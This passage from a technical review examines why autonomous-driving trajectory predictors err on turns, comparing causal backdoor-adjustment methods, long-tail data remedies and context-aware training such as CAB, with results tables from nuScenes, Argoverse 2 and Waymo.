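All six networks improved on the re-run baseline, by 0.02 to 0.07 m in average error. Against the published figures, the gains are only 0 to 0.03 m, and STGAT with backdoor adjustment has a larger final error than the published STGAT. The re-run baseline is the fairer comparison because it was trained under the same conditions. But the two re-runs of STGAT differ from each other by 0.06 m in final error, which is as large as some of the gains.

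As a control, Ge and colleagues replaced their layer of learned environments with an ordinary attention layer. STGAT did not improve with that layer, so the learned vectors do matter. But they might help for reasons unrelated to a backdoor path, since a store of typical patterns could be useful to any predictor. The networks in the table also received no map or image of the surroundings, and neither group scored turns separately.

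### How the method works for vehicles

Wang and colleagues argue that these earlier methods separate the environment into its parts incompletely. They combine the two methods, using backdoor adjustment for the map and subtraction for the traffic:

$$\tilde{Y} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} g_\theta(X, s_i, T)\, P(s_i), \qquad P(s_i) = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad Y = \tilde{Y} - \tilde{Y}_c$$

Here g_θ is the network, sᵢ is one version of the map, and Ỹ_c is the result of a second pass with the history set to zero. The calculation goes as follows:

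1. The network encodes the history, the neighbours' tracks and the lane map as vectors. It also encodes a top-down image of the scene.
2. A diffusion model generates n variants of the map vectors. Such a model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds random noise to real examples, so that it can start from noise and arrive at something that resembles them. Wang and colleagues train it beforehand and then keep it fixed.
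3. The network relates the history to each map variant, to the image and to the neighbours, and refines its estimate of where the car is heading over several rounds.
4. It repeats the refinement with zeros in place of the history.
5. A decoder combines the vectors from both passes and produces a probability for each manoeuvre, with paths to match.

The formula averages over kinds of road, but real maps are not sorted into kinds, so a diffusion model generates variants to average over instead. These variants are samples, and they may not correspond to distinct kinds of road such as crossroads, bends and straight stretches. Wang and colleagues give each variant a weight of 1/n, which they justify by the principle of maximum entropy. This principle treats all categories as equally likely when nothing is known about their frequencies. But if the diffusion model reproduces the mix of roads in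 its training data, most of the variants will be common layouts. Equal weights for the variants would then weight each layout by how common it is, so rare layouts would still get little weight.

The true map also remains in the calculation, because the top-down image shows the actual road. This helps accuracy, since a forecast averaged over imaginary roads would be useless at a real junction. But it also means that the network's forecast is not the adjusted quantity in the formula, and any gain in accuracy may have little to do with confounding.

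### Results on nuScenes and other datasets

The table compares the model with the closest competing models on nuScenes and with versions of itself that each lack one component. Errors are in metres, and the first two columns give minADE over five and ten paths.

| Model | minADE, 5 paths | minADE, 10 paths | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath (2019) | 1.44 | 1.14 | 7.69 |
| PGP | 1.27 | 0.94 | 7.17 |
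| LAformer | 1.19 | 0.93 | 6.95 |
| NEST | 1.18 | not given | 6.87 |
| *Beyond Patterns*, full model | 1.17 | 0.93 | 6.71 |
| without the top-down image | 1.27 | 1.12 | not given |
| without refinement over several rounds | 1.45 | 1.21 | not given |
| without the fusion of the target's and neighbours' tracks | 1.24 | 1.07 | not given |
| without the causal parts | 1.59 | 1.35 | not given |

The lead over NEST is 0.01 m, or about 1 per cent, and over ten paths the model ties with LAformer. The table doesn't show the spread across training runs, so a lead this small could be due to chance. In final error the lead over NEST is 2.3 per cent, although Wang and colleagues claim at least 4 per cent. They also say the improvement is greatest at intersections, but none of their tables separates intersections from other roads, or turns from straight driving.

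Their strongest evidence is the rise in error from 1.17 m to 1.59 m when they removed the causal parts. That version dropped the map variants and the second pass and used a simpler decoder, so the effects of the three changes cannot be separated. It also did worse than MultiPath, a 2019 predictor with no causal parts. Removing the refinement stage while keeping the causal parts raised the error to 1.45 m. The network seems to depend heavily on having all its components, so a large rise after removing several is weak evidence about what any one of them does.

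Wang and colleagues also tested the model in unfamiliar places, where spurious correlations should fail. They split nuScenes into its four districts, Boston Seaport and three in Singapore (Queenstown, Holland Village and One-North), and a statistical test showed that driving behaviour differed between them. They trained on one district, tested on the others, and plotted their model's minADE alongside those of PGP and the predictor DEMO. They described their model's performance in new districts as robust. The comparison did not include their network without the causal parts, so an advantage over PGP or DEMO could come from the image encoder or the refinement stage.

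Another test added noise to the observed positions, with more noise where the car's velocity was changing quickly, as it does in a turn. The noise strength was 1 or 2 in training and 8 or 16 in testing. At strength 8 the model's minADE rose by 13 per cent, from 1.17 m to 1.32 m, while PGP's and NEST's each rose by 23 per cent. This supports the claim that the model is more robust to disturbed inputs. The scores are again averages over all manoeuvres, and the test again includes no version of the model without the causal parts.

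The model also had the lowest overall error on four other datasets, usually by a small margin. On HighD, its error at five seconds was 0.58 m, against 0.62 m for the next best model. HighD was recorded on German motorways, so this result has little bearing on turns at junctions.

The only evidence specific to turns is a figure with a few example scenes. Wang and colleagues added their causal components to PGP and compared it with the original in places where a lane forks. They credit "our integrated model" with handling these scenes, but write in the same sentence that "both the original and enhanced PGP versions fail to predict turning maneuvers". The wording is the same in the preprint and the published IJCAI version. It may be a slip, since the "integrated model" seems to be the enhanced PGP. As printed, it means that adding the causal components did not fix the failures on turns. The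 paper gives no error values for the enhanced PGP, so there is no other way to check.

### Applying the idea to planning

*CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies backdoor adjustment to VAD-tiny, the small version of a planner that turns camera images into vectors for objects, map elements and moving road users, and plans from those vectors. In the paper's example of confounding, the other cars in the training data brake mostly at junctions, so the planner may learn to slow down at every junction, including empty ones, and react slowly to a car braking elsewhere.

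The kinds of context that matter are unknown, so Tang and colleagues build a dictionary of them in advance. They run a trained VAD over the whole training set, save its internal vectors, and sort them with K-means clustering into 10 groups for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for road users. The centre of each group becomes a dictionary entry. They then train a new planner from scratch with extra layers. These layers estimate the part of each internal vector that can be reconstructed from the dictionary and subtract a learned fraction of that part. For example, the vector for a bus cutting in from the next lane may mostly resemble "vehicle in a straight lane". Subtracting some of the part that matches this entry should make the bus's sideways motion easier to detect.

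Tang and colleagues call this an approximation of backdoor adjustment. Their derivation has a gap, however. It assumes that a network's output is the sum of a causal part and a part due to context, and finds that the adjusted forecast depends on

$$\phi_{\text{causal}} + \mathbb{E}_z[\phi_{\text{spurious}}(z)]$$

The adjustment formula gives the causal part plus the average contribution of the contexts z. The paper states that an ordinary network learns roughly this sum, which would mean that the network needs no adjustment. The paper's method subtracts the average contribution, which the formula keeps. The subtraction may still be useful, but the formula does not justify it.

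Unlike *Beyond Patterns*, their paper reports separate scores for turns on nuScenes, using the driving command to tell them from straight driving. Errors are in metres, averaged over three seconds.

| Score | VAD-tiny | *CausalVAD* | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error, all samples | 0.74 | 0.54 | 27% |
| Error, straight | 0.75 | 0.55 | 27% |
| Error, turns | 1.07 | 0.69 | 36% |
| Collisions, all samples | 0.44% | 0.11% | 75% |
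| Collisions, turns | 0.29% | 0.19% | 34% |

The error on turns was 43 per cent higher than on straight driving for VAD-tiny and 25 per cent higher for the new planner. Most of the improvement therefore applied to straight driving as well as turns, with an extra gain on turns. This is the best evidence so far that a method built on the confounding view helps with turns. DiffusionDrive, which does not adjust for confounders, had a gap of only 9 per cent on Turning-nuScenes, although that test selects its turns differently.

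The figures are also inconsistent. For both planners, the error over all samples is lower than both the error on straight driving and the error on turns, which is impossible if every sample belongs to one of those two groups. Tang and colleagues may have used different runs or a different way of averaging. The size of the gain on turns will remain uncertain until somebody repeats the comparison.

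Chen and colleagues disagree with Tang and colleagues about which input misleads a network. Chen and colleagues want it to attend more to a person's own motion and less to the environment. Tang and colleagues treat the car's own past motion as the misleading shortcut, and want the planner to respond to its surroundings. To test this, they set the car's velocity input to zero. VAD-tiny's error rose from 0.74 m to 6.94 m, and that of their own planner rose from 0.54 m to 4.80 m. Both errors grew roughly ninefold, so in proportion the new planner still depended on velocity almost as much as VAD-tiny did.

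The new planner was much less sensitive to disturbed map information than VAD-tiny. Under the strongest noise on the map vectors, VAD-tiny's error rose to 2.35 m and the new planner's only to 0.86 m. Tang and colleagues take this as proof that they removed the spurious links. But a planner that used the map less would give the same result, and using the map less would be a drawback on turns.

In Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator, the success rate rose from 14.2 per cent with VAD-tiny to 19.4 per cent. DriveMoE, a planner from 2025, reached 48.6 per cent. Adding the new layers to SparseDrive, another planner, cut its error on nuScenes from 0.58 m to 0.53 m, so the benefit is not limited to VAD. It is less clear that the benefit comes from removing confounders. Tang and colleagues tried each type of layer alone, other dictionary sizes and other clustering methods, but every version used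 a dictionary built from the training data. Adding the same layers with a dictionary of random vectors would show whether the recorded contexts matter or the extra layers help by themselves.

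## The view that the training data hold too few turns

A simpler explanation for the larger errors on turns is that the training data contain too few turns. Training lowers the average error over all recorded paths, so if few of those paths are turns, a network can do well on average and still predict turns badly. Researchers who take this view usually write about the long tail, the many driving situations that are each rare in the data, including turns, sudden braking and near-collisions.

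### A junction with 100 vehicles

Suppose that 100 recorded vehicles approach a junction with identical histories. A few seconds later, 95 of them are near a point 40 m ahead, written (40, 0). The other 5 have turned left and are at (15, 15), which is 15 m ahead and 15 m to the left. A network that outputs one path and minimises the squared error puts the end of that path at the average position:

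$$0.95 \times (40, 0) + 0.05 \times (15, 15) = (38.75, 0.75)$$

This point is 1.5 m from the straight group and 27.7 m from the turners. It is hard to tell from the average error of 2.8 m that the forecast is useless for every vehicle that turned. Minimising the plain distance instead of its square would not help, because the best endpoint would then be exactly (40, 0), which lowers the average error to 1.5 m but misses the turners by 29.2 m.

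Two hypotheses could cover both groups, but best-of-K training does not guarantee that they will. Suppose the straight group drives at varying speeds, so its endpoints follow a bell curve along the road with a standard deviation of 8 m. If one hypothesis goes to each group, the turners have no error and the straight group has a mean squared error of 8² = 64. The mean squared error over all vehicles is then 0.95 × 64 = 60.8.

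The predictor can instead use both hypotheses for straight driving, one slow and one fast, ending 6.4 m short of the 40 m mark and 6.4 m beyond it. The straight group's mean squared error then falls to 23.3. The turning vehicles are 23.9 m from the slow path, the nearer of the two, so their squared error is about 572.

| Arrangement of the two hypotheses | 5% turners | 20% turners |
|---|---|---|
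| One for each group | 60.8 | 51.2 |
| One slow and one fast, both straight | 50.7 | 133 |

When 5 per cent of the vehicles turn, the arrangement with no path for the turn has the lower error. When 20 per cent turn, the other arrangement does. The two errors are equal when about 7 per cent turn.

Real predictors usually output five or six paths, and six would be enough here. Five straight paths and one turn would have a mean squared error of about 5, against about 20 for six straight paths. Six straight paths would have the lower error only if fewer than about one vehicle in 200 turned. At a real junction, though, the six paths also have to cover right turns, sharp and wide turns, and cars that stop. The training data also never contain 100 identical histories at one junction, so the network has to learn from different junctions which situations call for a turning path. A shortage of examples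 may do most of its harm by making this harder to learn.

### Hard cases scattered among easy ones

Makansi, Çiçek and colleagues (2021), in *On Exposing the Challenging Long Tail in Future Prediction of Traffic Actors*, looked for this harm inside a trained network. They first measured how hard each recorded case is to predict, using the error of a Kalman filter, a classic tracking method that estimates a road user's current motion and extends it into the future. The error is small for a car that keeps going as before and large for one that turns or brakes hard.

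Makansi and colleagues then trained Trajectron++, a predictor that represents the road users in a scene as a graph, with a form of best-of-K training. To see how the network organised its training cases, they took the vector it computes for each case in a crowded pedestrian scene and projected all the vectors onto a plane. The hard cases lay scattered among the easy ones. For one hard case, the forecast resembled those for its easy neighbours and missed how the pedestrian was moving with a group. They concluded that when a hard case is surrounded by easy ones, the network forecasts it using shortcuts that suit the easy ones.

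A flat projection can distort distances, so the picture alone is weak evidence. They tested the idea by changing the arrangement with a contrastive loss, an extra training term that pulls the vectors of similar cases together and pushes others apart. For case i with vector zᵢ, and with Pᵢ the other cases in the same training batch that are about equally hard, it is

$$L_i^{\text{contrastive}} = -\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{j \in P_i} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_k/\tau)}$$

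The product zᵢ · zⱼ is large when two vectors point the same way, and τ sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss is lower when case i is closer to cases of similar difficulty than to the rest of the batch. In the junction example, minimising the loss would move the vectors for the five turners closer to one another and to those for turners at other junctions, so that the network could learn what they have in common.

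On its own, the loss would group all the hard cases together, whether they involve turning, braking or avoiding a pedestrian, and the network could no longer tell them apart. Makansi and colleagues therefore added it to the normal training loss, with a weight chosen on validation data. They compared this method with two standard remedies for unbalanced data. Resampling shows the network rare cases more often, and reweighting multiplies their errors by a larger factor. Both remedies need classes, so the researchers sorted the cases into bins by Kalman-filter error, using 36 bins for nuScenes.

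The table gives minFDE over all test cases and over the hardest 1 per cent. The first four columns are in metres. The last two come from a different predictor that forecasts positions in the camera image.

| Training | nuScenes, all | nuScenes, hardest 1% | Pedestrians, all | Pedestrians, hardest 1% | Camera, all | Camera, hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 7.10 | 36.16 |
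| Resampling | 0.37 | 1.33 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 10.20 | 21.62 |
| Reweighting by class frequency | 0.58 | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 14.47 | 16.20 |
| Contrastive loss | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 7.04 | 27.49 |

The contrastive loss cut the error on the hardest cases by 17 to 24 per cent without raising the average error. Resampling raised the error on the hardest nuScenes cases by 30 per cent. Makansi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Showing the same few paths many times adds no new information, and a network can reduce its training error by memorising them. Discarding common cases until the groups are equal would leave only 10 of the 100 vehicles at the junction.

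Reweighting has a different drawback, which also appears in the junction example. If each turning vehicle counts 19 times, the two groups carry equal weight and the single predicted path ends at (27.5, 7.5). That point is 14.6 m from every vehicle's true endpoint, so the average error rises from 2.8 m to 14.6 m. In the camera test, reweighting did much better than the contrastive loss on the hardest cases, but it doubled the average error.

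Makansi and colleagues did not score turns separately. They show three nuScenes vehicles that change direction, for which the normally trained model predicted a straight path and the contrastively trained model followed the recorded one. They also show a failure, in which a vehicle turned right but its vector stayed among the easy cases because it resembled no other hard case. The method can only help a rare case that has others like it in the data.

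### Repeating rare examples in larger datasets

In later tests on larger datasets, resampling was less harmful but not very useful. Lian, Zhang and Li (2025) added four remedies to QCNet, a strong recent predictor, and compared these versions with their own network, CDKFormer, on Argoverse 2. One of the remedies, FEND, is a later contrastive method that groups paths by their shape. The table gives minFDE in metres over six predicted paths, for all cases and for the 10% and 5% of cases they rated rarest and hardest.

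| Model | All | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 1.41 | 2.77 | 3.55 |
| QCNet, balanced sampling | 1.45 | 2.74 | 3.48 |
| QCNet, reweighting | 1.44 | 2.75 | 3.50 |
| QCNet, contrastive loss | 1.43 | 2.74 | 3.49 |
| QCNet, FEND | 1.43 | 2.73 | 3.46 |
| CDKFormer | 1.42 | 2.58 | 2.92 |

All four remedies improved results on the rarest cases by 1 to 3 per cent and made the average result slightly worse. The gains should have been larger if a shortage of examples were the only thing limiting QCNet and rebalancing were a good substitute for new examples.

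Planners and other driving models still use resampling. In *FlowDrive*, Wang, Taş and colleagues (2025) report that a sample of a million nuPlan training scenarios might include 350,000 in which the car is stationary and only one in which it changes lane behind another vehicle. They compared two ways of balancing the data for a planner. One uses nuPlan's scenario labels, such as "turning" or "merging". The other sorts the recorded future paths into 20 clusters by shape and samples each cluster in inverse proportion to its size. They adopted the clusters for FlowDrive after finding them effective in closed-loop tests. Balancing by label would be risky for a label with a single example, because with exact inverse weights the network would see that one lane change as often as all 350,000 stationary scenarios together.

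*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), a study of models that generate how a driving scene will unfold, uses a cruder rule that includes every turning clip five times in the training data. This raised the share of turns from 12.6 to 42 per cent of the clips.

### A separate branch for unusual cases

CDKFormer did much better than the adjusted versions of QCNet on the rarest cases, and its endpoint error on the rarest 5 per cent was 18 per cent below QCNet's. Lian and colleagues gave it extra inputs that describe how far the scene departs from steady driving: changes in the target's speed and heading, the neighbours' speeds relative to the target, and the differences between all the vehicles' headings. One decoding branch uses the whole scene, another uses only the target's motion and these extra inputs, and a learned weight blends the two. The second branch also has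 its own training loss, which counts rare cases more heavily.

Most of the improvement seems to come from parts of the network that were not built for the long tail. When Lian and colleagues removed the extra inputs, the error on the top 5 per cent rose from 2.92 m to 3.10 m, still far below QCNet's 3.55 m. Removing the branch for rare cases, which uses the weighted loss, raised it only to 2.94 m. The parts built for the long tail therefore account for at most about a third of the 0.63 m gap to QCNet.

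### Newer contrastive methods

Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AMD*, developed the contrastive idea further. Several of them, including Haicheng Liao, also worked on *Beyond Patterns*, so the same people have treated confounding and rare data as causes of the problem. Training AMD involves four additions:

1. It makes altered copies of each history by removing redundant points, shifting the path, deleting points at random or keeping only a stretch of it.
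2. A contrastive loss pulls the vectors of the original and the copy together and pushes away the most similar vectors from other paths.
3. Every so often, K-means clustering sorts all the vectors into groups, which serve as provisional labels.
4. Another contrastive loss pulls each group together, with weights that stop large groups from dominating.

*SAIL* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) built on this. It also learns to estimate how hard, risky and irregular each path is, and uses these properties to choose which alteration to apply. The table compares both methods with earlier ones on nuScenes over two seconds, giving minADE and minFDE in metres. "Hardest" means the cases with the largest endpoint errors under an earlier model, and "rest" means everything outside the hardest 5 per cent.

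| Model | Hardest 1% | Rest | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ with contrastive loss | 1.28 / 2.85 | 0.15 / 0.24 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| FEND | 1.21 / 2.50 | 0.14 / 0.20 | 0.17 / 0.26 |
| CSD | 1.06 / 2.22 | not given | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| AMD | 1.08 / 1.66 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.21 / 0.21 |
| SAIL | 1.02 / 1.58 | 0.16 / 0.19 | 0.17 / 0.23 |

SAIL's endpoint error on the hardest 1 per cent of cases is 29 per cent lower than that of the best earlier method, CSD. On ordinary cases, SAIL's error along the path is 0.02 m higher than FEND's, and AMD's is 0.04 m higher. Rao and colleagues describe this as a trade-off of training SAIL to concentrate on rare cases.

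The way the hardest cases were chosen exaggerates SAIL's lead. A model's worst cases are partly bad luck, so a different model will usually do better on them even if it is no better overall. The hardest cases in SAIL were chosen using Trajectron++, which puts methods built on Trajectron++ at a disadvantage. Rao and colleagues address this with a fairer six-second test that judged each model on its own worst 1 per cent of cases. SAIL's endpoint error in that test was 17.21 m, against 18.78 m for the next best model, Q-EANet, a lead of 8 per cent. The two leads are not strictly comparable because the competing models were different.

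AMD's own comparisons cast doubt on whether these methods work by correcting for rarity. Together, its four additions cut endpoint error from 2.41 m to 1.66 m on the hardest 1 per cent of cases and from 0.23 m to 0.16 m on the rest. Both errors fell by about 30 per cent, so the additions helped ordinary cases proportionally as much as rare ones, as any general improvement in training would.

### Generating new examples

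If repeating rare cases leads to memorising, another option is to make new ones. Park, Surana and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Active Learning for Long-tail Trajectory Prediction via Controllable Diffusion Model*, do this with a traffic simulator that learned from real recordings. Their method, GALTraj, leaves the predictor's design unchanged and works as follows:

1. Train the predictor normally for two thirds of the planned training time.
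2. Find the training scenes in which its error for at least one road user exceeds a set limit. These were always less than 5 per cent of the scenes.
3. Use the simulator, a diffusion model, to generate new futures for everyone in those scenes. A road user whose path the predictor missed stays close to the recorded path. Those who interact with that road user may vary more, and everyone else can do something new, within limits that keep them on the road and out of collisions.
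4. Shift the time window at random, so that part of the generated future becomes history.
5. Add the new scenes to the training data, continue training, and repeat from step 2.

Park and colleagues used QCNet to test the method against the alternatives on two datasets, giving every method the same number of training samples. The hardest 1 per cent are again the cases on which a previously trained model did worst, scored by minADE in metres, while the overall score is minFDE.

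| Training | Waymo, hardest 1% | Waymo, all | Argoverse 2, hardest 1% | Argoverse 2, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.81 | 0.654 | 4.47 | 0.545 |
| Resampling | 4.30 | 0.668 | 4.04 | 0.571 |
| Contrastive loss | 4.12 | 0.613 | 3.92 | 0.544 |
| Generated scenes without special treatment of rare paths | 4.56 | 0.612 | 4.40 | 0.530 |
| GALTraj | 3.43 | 0.558 | 3.76 | 0.524 |

The overall errors are far lower than those Lian and colleagues report for QCNet on Argoverse 2, because Park and colleagues score every road user in the scene. GALTraj reduced the error on the hardest cases by 29 per cent on Waymo and 16 per cent on Argoverse 2, and unlike resampling it also lowered the average error. It had a similar effect on another predictor, MTR, cutting its error on the hardest Waymo cases by 24 per cent. This is the strongest result among the remedies, because the predictor is the same before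 and after and the gain is larger on hard cases than on ordinary ones.

Park and colleagues also ran the test on the Waymo scenes that the network had trained on, where the error on the hardest 1 per cent fell by 69 per cent, from 7.38 m to 2.29 m. They take this as evidence that existing predictors are large enough to learn rare cases and need only better training. But the error fell by only 29 per cent on new scenes, which suggests that much of the improvement was specific to the scenes that the method had varied.

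GALTraj also cannot supply a manoeuvre that the recordings lack. A U-turn in a generated scene is nearly the same as the recorded one, on the same road but with different traffic around it. *A Trajectory Generator for High-Density Traffic and Diverse Agent-Interaction Scenarios* (2025) raises this objection to reused and altered data in general, and instead creates whole new scenes on real maps. However, a predictor trained on new scenes could learn patterns specific to the simulator along with the manoeuvre.

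### Whether these definitions of "rare" pick out turns

The remedies aim at different cases, because researchers disagree about what belongs to the long tail. Park and colleagues object to Kalman-filter errors and to clustering, since neither shows where the predictor in training actually fails. Rao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Semantic Meta-Learning Framework for Long-Tail Motion Forecasting in Autonomous Driving*, object to using a model's errors, because these reflect that model's biases and do not explain why a case is rare. Their model, SAML, computes a continuous "tail index" from the motion itself. Its ingredients include changes of speed, the risk of collision and the curvature of the path,

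$$\kappa = \frac{|v_x a_y - v_y a_x|}{(v_x^2 + v_y^2)^{3/2}}$$

where v is velocity and a is acceleration. On a bend with a radius of 10 m, κ is 0.1 per metre, and on a straight road it is zero.

*LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) defines rarity by the combination of the target's behaviour and its social surroundings. It sorts each into types and holds some pairings out of the training data. A leading predictor did 5.0 per cent worse on the unseen pairings in one version of the test and 14.7 per cent worse in a harder version. The paper's changes to the predictor cut those gaps to 2.8 and 11.5 per cent. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) describes a driving policy trained with extra weight on rare braking and on pulling away from a stop.

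| Method | What counts as rare | Does a turn count? |
|---|---|---|
| Makansi and colleagues | Large error when a filter extends the current motion | Usually, but so does hard braking |
| CDKFormer | Large error of a trained model, combined with an unusual endpoint | Sometimes |
| AMD and SAIL | Large error, high collision risk, or irregular motion | Sharp turns do, as irregular motion |
| GALTraj | The predictor currently fails on the scene | Only if the predictor misses it |
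| SAML | High learned index of speed change, curvature and risk | If the car has begun to turn |
| FlowDrive | The future path belongs to a small cluster of shapes | If few paths have that shape |
| LongComp | Unseen pairing of behaviour and surroundings | Only in a new pairing |
| *Breaking survivorship bias* | Sideways movement of at least 2 m | Yes, and some lane changes do too |
| *RedLight-VLA* | Unusual braking or pulling away | Not at a steady speed |

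Lian and colleagues measured how many turns their definition of the long tail includes. Among the tenth of Argoverse 2 cases with the highest scores, 27 per cent were clear turns and 73 per cent went straight. Among the tenth with the lowest scores, 88 per cent went straight. Turns are therefore over-represented in the long tail, but a method can improve its results there mainly by better predicting straight paths with unusual speeds.

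Rao and colleagues compared their three definitions in SAIL by taking the top 5 per cent of cases under each one and measuring the overlap between each pair of sets, as a share of all the cases in either set. Prediction error and collision risk overlapped by 1.4 per cent. Prediction error and irregular motion, which they measure from sudden changes in acceleration and the speed of turning, overlapped by 4.8 per cent. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 2.6 per cent, so the riskiest cases were only about half as likely as chance would predict to be among the hardest to forecast. The cases with the most irregular motion were nearly twice as likely, but still only about 9 per cent of them were among the hardest. A method that improves the "hardest 1 per cent" may therefore have done little for sharp turns.

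SAIL is also one of the few methods with results reported separately for turns. The table gives minFDE in metres at six seconds on nuScenes.

| Model | Normal driving | Sharp turns | Extra error on turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-EANet | 0.89 | 1.37 | 54% |
| SAIL | 0.78 | 1.28 | 64% |

SAIL reduced the endpoint error by 7 per cent on sharp turns and by 12 per cent on normal driving, so the relative gap grew. The error along the whole path fell by 3 per cent on turns and stayed the same on normal driving. Both improvements on turns were small next to the 29 per cent improvement on the hardest cases.

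Even these figures need checking, because Rao and colleagues had already published the same prediction errors for AMD. At four and six seconds, the errors of AMD and SAIL match to the centimetre in every category of motion, although the two models differ on other tests. Two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to match so closely, so one model's errors were probably reported for both.

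A definition can also miss a turn if it relies only on past motion. SAML and CDKFormer use their measures of unusual motion while forecasting, so they can compute them only from the history. A car that has driven straight for two seconds and is about to turn has a curvature of zero and a steady heading, so it counts as ordinary by those measures. This is the kind of "blind turn" on which WIMP's endpoint error was three times its average. Clustering by future path, as in FlowDrive, avoids this problem because it needs the clusters only during training, when the future is known.

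## The view that models extrapolate the vehicle's own motion and neglect the scene

Before a "blind turn", a car can have the same past motion as one that will go straight. The only visible difference may be in the scene, for example if the turning car is in a left-turn lane. In *Raising context awareness in motion forecasting*, Ben-Younes, Zablocki and colleagues (2021) argue that predictors make too little use of this information. In their view, past motion predicts the next few seconds so well that the network learns to rely on it and never learns to use the map properly.

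This diagnosis is the opposite of the idea that road layout misleads the network. Chen and colleagues strengthen the role of the vehicle's history, whereas Ben-Younes and colleagues push the prediction away from the forecast that past motion alone would give.

A calculation shows why training might settle on the history. Let C be the scene context, S and T together. The most that the context can lower the average likelihood loss is

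$$I(Y; C \mid X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log P(Y \mid X, C) - \log P(Y \mid X)\big]$$

The conditional mutual information measures how much the context improves the forecast of Y for a model that already has the history X. Suppose the context makes no difference in 950 of 1,000 cases, and in the other 50 it raises the probability of the manoeuvre the driver chose from 0.1 to 0.8. The loss falls by ln 8, or about 2.1, in each of those cases, but by only 0.1 on average. Few training cases therefore push the network to use the map. The best possible network would still use it, so only experiments can show whether real networks fail to do so.

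### Forecasting with and without the scene

Ben-Younes and colleagues trained two forecasters, Trajectron++ and HalentNet, on nuScenes, each once with the scene context and once without it, as a blind model. HalentNet is a version of Trajectron++ trained against a second network that learns to distinguish HalentNet's paths from real ones. The researchers scored only the most probable path, so the errors are much larger than best-of-K errors.

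Giving the models the scene made little difference to their errors. Trajectron++ had an endpoint error of 10.45 m at six seconds with the scene and 10.94 m without it, and at four seconds the errors were 4.15 m and 4.32 m. HalentNet did slightly worse with the scene (8.83 m) than without it (8.64 m). Trajectron++ also sent 23 per cent of its most probable paths off the drivable area, compared with 14 per cent for a rule that keeps every vehicle at its current velocity.

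Ben-Younes and colleagues predicted each path with four simple rules, which hold either speed or acceleration constant and either heading or turning rate constant, and kept whichever prediction was closest to the recorded path. This "physics oracle" had an endpoint error of 9.09 m, lower than that of Trajectron++. They treat it as a rough limit on what a model can achieve from motion alone, but it is not a real limit, because the blind HalentNet did better.

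### Training a forecaster to differ from a blind one

Their remedy, CAB, uses a blind forecast during training. It relies on the fact that Trajectron++ forecasts in two stages. The network first assigns probabilities to a small set of high-level decisions, z, and then predicts a path for each decision. Training with CAB works as follows:

1. The network makes a forecast from the history X and the context C.
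2. The same network makes a blind forecast, with an empty input C̃ in place of the context.
3. The normal training loss corrects both forecasts towards the recorded path, so the blind one becomes a reasonable estimate of what the history alone implies.
4. An extra term lowers the loss when the two forecasts assign different probabilities to the decisions. This term adjusts only the full forecast. Otherwise the network could widen the gap by making its blind forecast worse.

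The total loss is

$$L = L_{\text{full}} + \lambda L_{\text{blind}} - \lambda_{\text{KL}} \sum_z p(z \mid X, C)\,\log\frac{p(z \mid X, C)}{p(z \mid X, \tilde{C})}$$

with λ = 1 and λ_KL = 5, which Ben-Younes and colleagues chose on validation data. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Suppose the blind forecast gives a 95 per cent chance of going straight and a 5 per cent chance of turning left. If the full forecast is the same, the divergence is zero. If the full forecast is 99 and 1 per cent, the divergence is only 0.02, but if it is 30 and 70 per cent, the divergence is 1.50. The extra term therefore rewards forecasts of decisions that the history makes unlikely, such as turns, and gives little reward for more confidence in the obvious one. Only the normal loss penalises forecasting a turn when nothing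 in the scene suggests one.

Ben-Younes and colleagues also tried two alternatives inspired by methods for networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks can learn to answer "yellow" to any question about a banana's colour without using the picture.

- Reweight adds an extra copy of each case's likelihood loss, multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is high when the blind forecast is poor. This resembles the reweighting of rare classes, but it needs no classes.
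- RUBiZ multiplies the full model's score for each decision by the blind model's score during training. Where the blind model is right, the combined forecast is nearly right and leaves little to correct. Where the blind model is wrong, the correction to the full model is larger.

The table gives endpoint errors in metres at six seconds and the share of most probable paths that leave the drivable area. The hardest cases are those where a Kalman filter's prediction is furthest from the recorded path, as in Makansi and colleagues.

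| Model | All cases | Off the road | Hardest 1% | Hardest 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, blind | 10.94 | 27% | 15.80 | 14.97 |
| Trajectron++ | 10.45 | 23% | 13.12 | 12.25 |
| HalentNet | 8.83 | 28% | 14.12 | 12.09 |
| Reweight | 8.58 | 17% | 14.00 | 12.58 |
| RUBiZ | 8.21 | 11% | 13.42 | 11.64 |
| CAB | 8.02 | 13% | 12.13 | 11.59 |

CAB reduced the average endpoint error by 23 per cent and nearly halved the share of predicted paths that leave the road. On average, its forecasts came within 1 m of the vehicle's true position, and stayed there, from 2.45 seconds beforehand, compared with 2.11 seconds for Trajectron++ with or without scene information.

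The results on the hardest cases fit the diagnosis less well. CAB beat Trajectron++ by 2.43 m across all cases, but by only 0.99 m on the hardest 1 per cent and 0.66 m on the hardest 3 per cent. Reweight and RUBiZ did worse than plain Trajectron++ on the hardest 1 per cent. If these methods worked by training the network to use the scene when the vehicle's past motion is misleading, the gains should have been largest on the hardest cases.

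A comparison with the blind version of Trajectron++ also casts doubt on this view. Adding the scene reduced the error by only 0.49 m on average, but by 2.68 m on the hardest 1 per cent of cases. Trajectron++ was therefore already using the scene in many of the cases that needed it, and the average gain was small partly because such cases are rare. An error of 13 m still leaves plenty of room for better use of the map.

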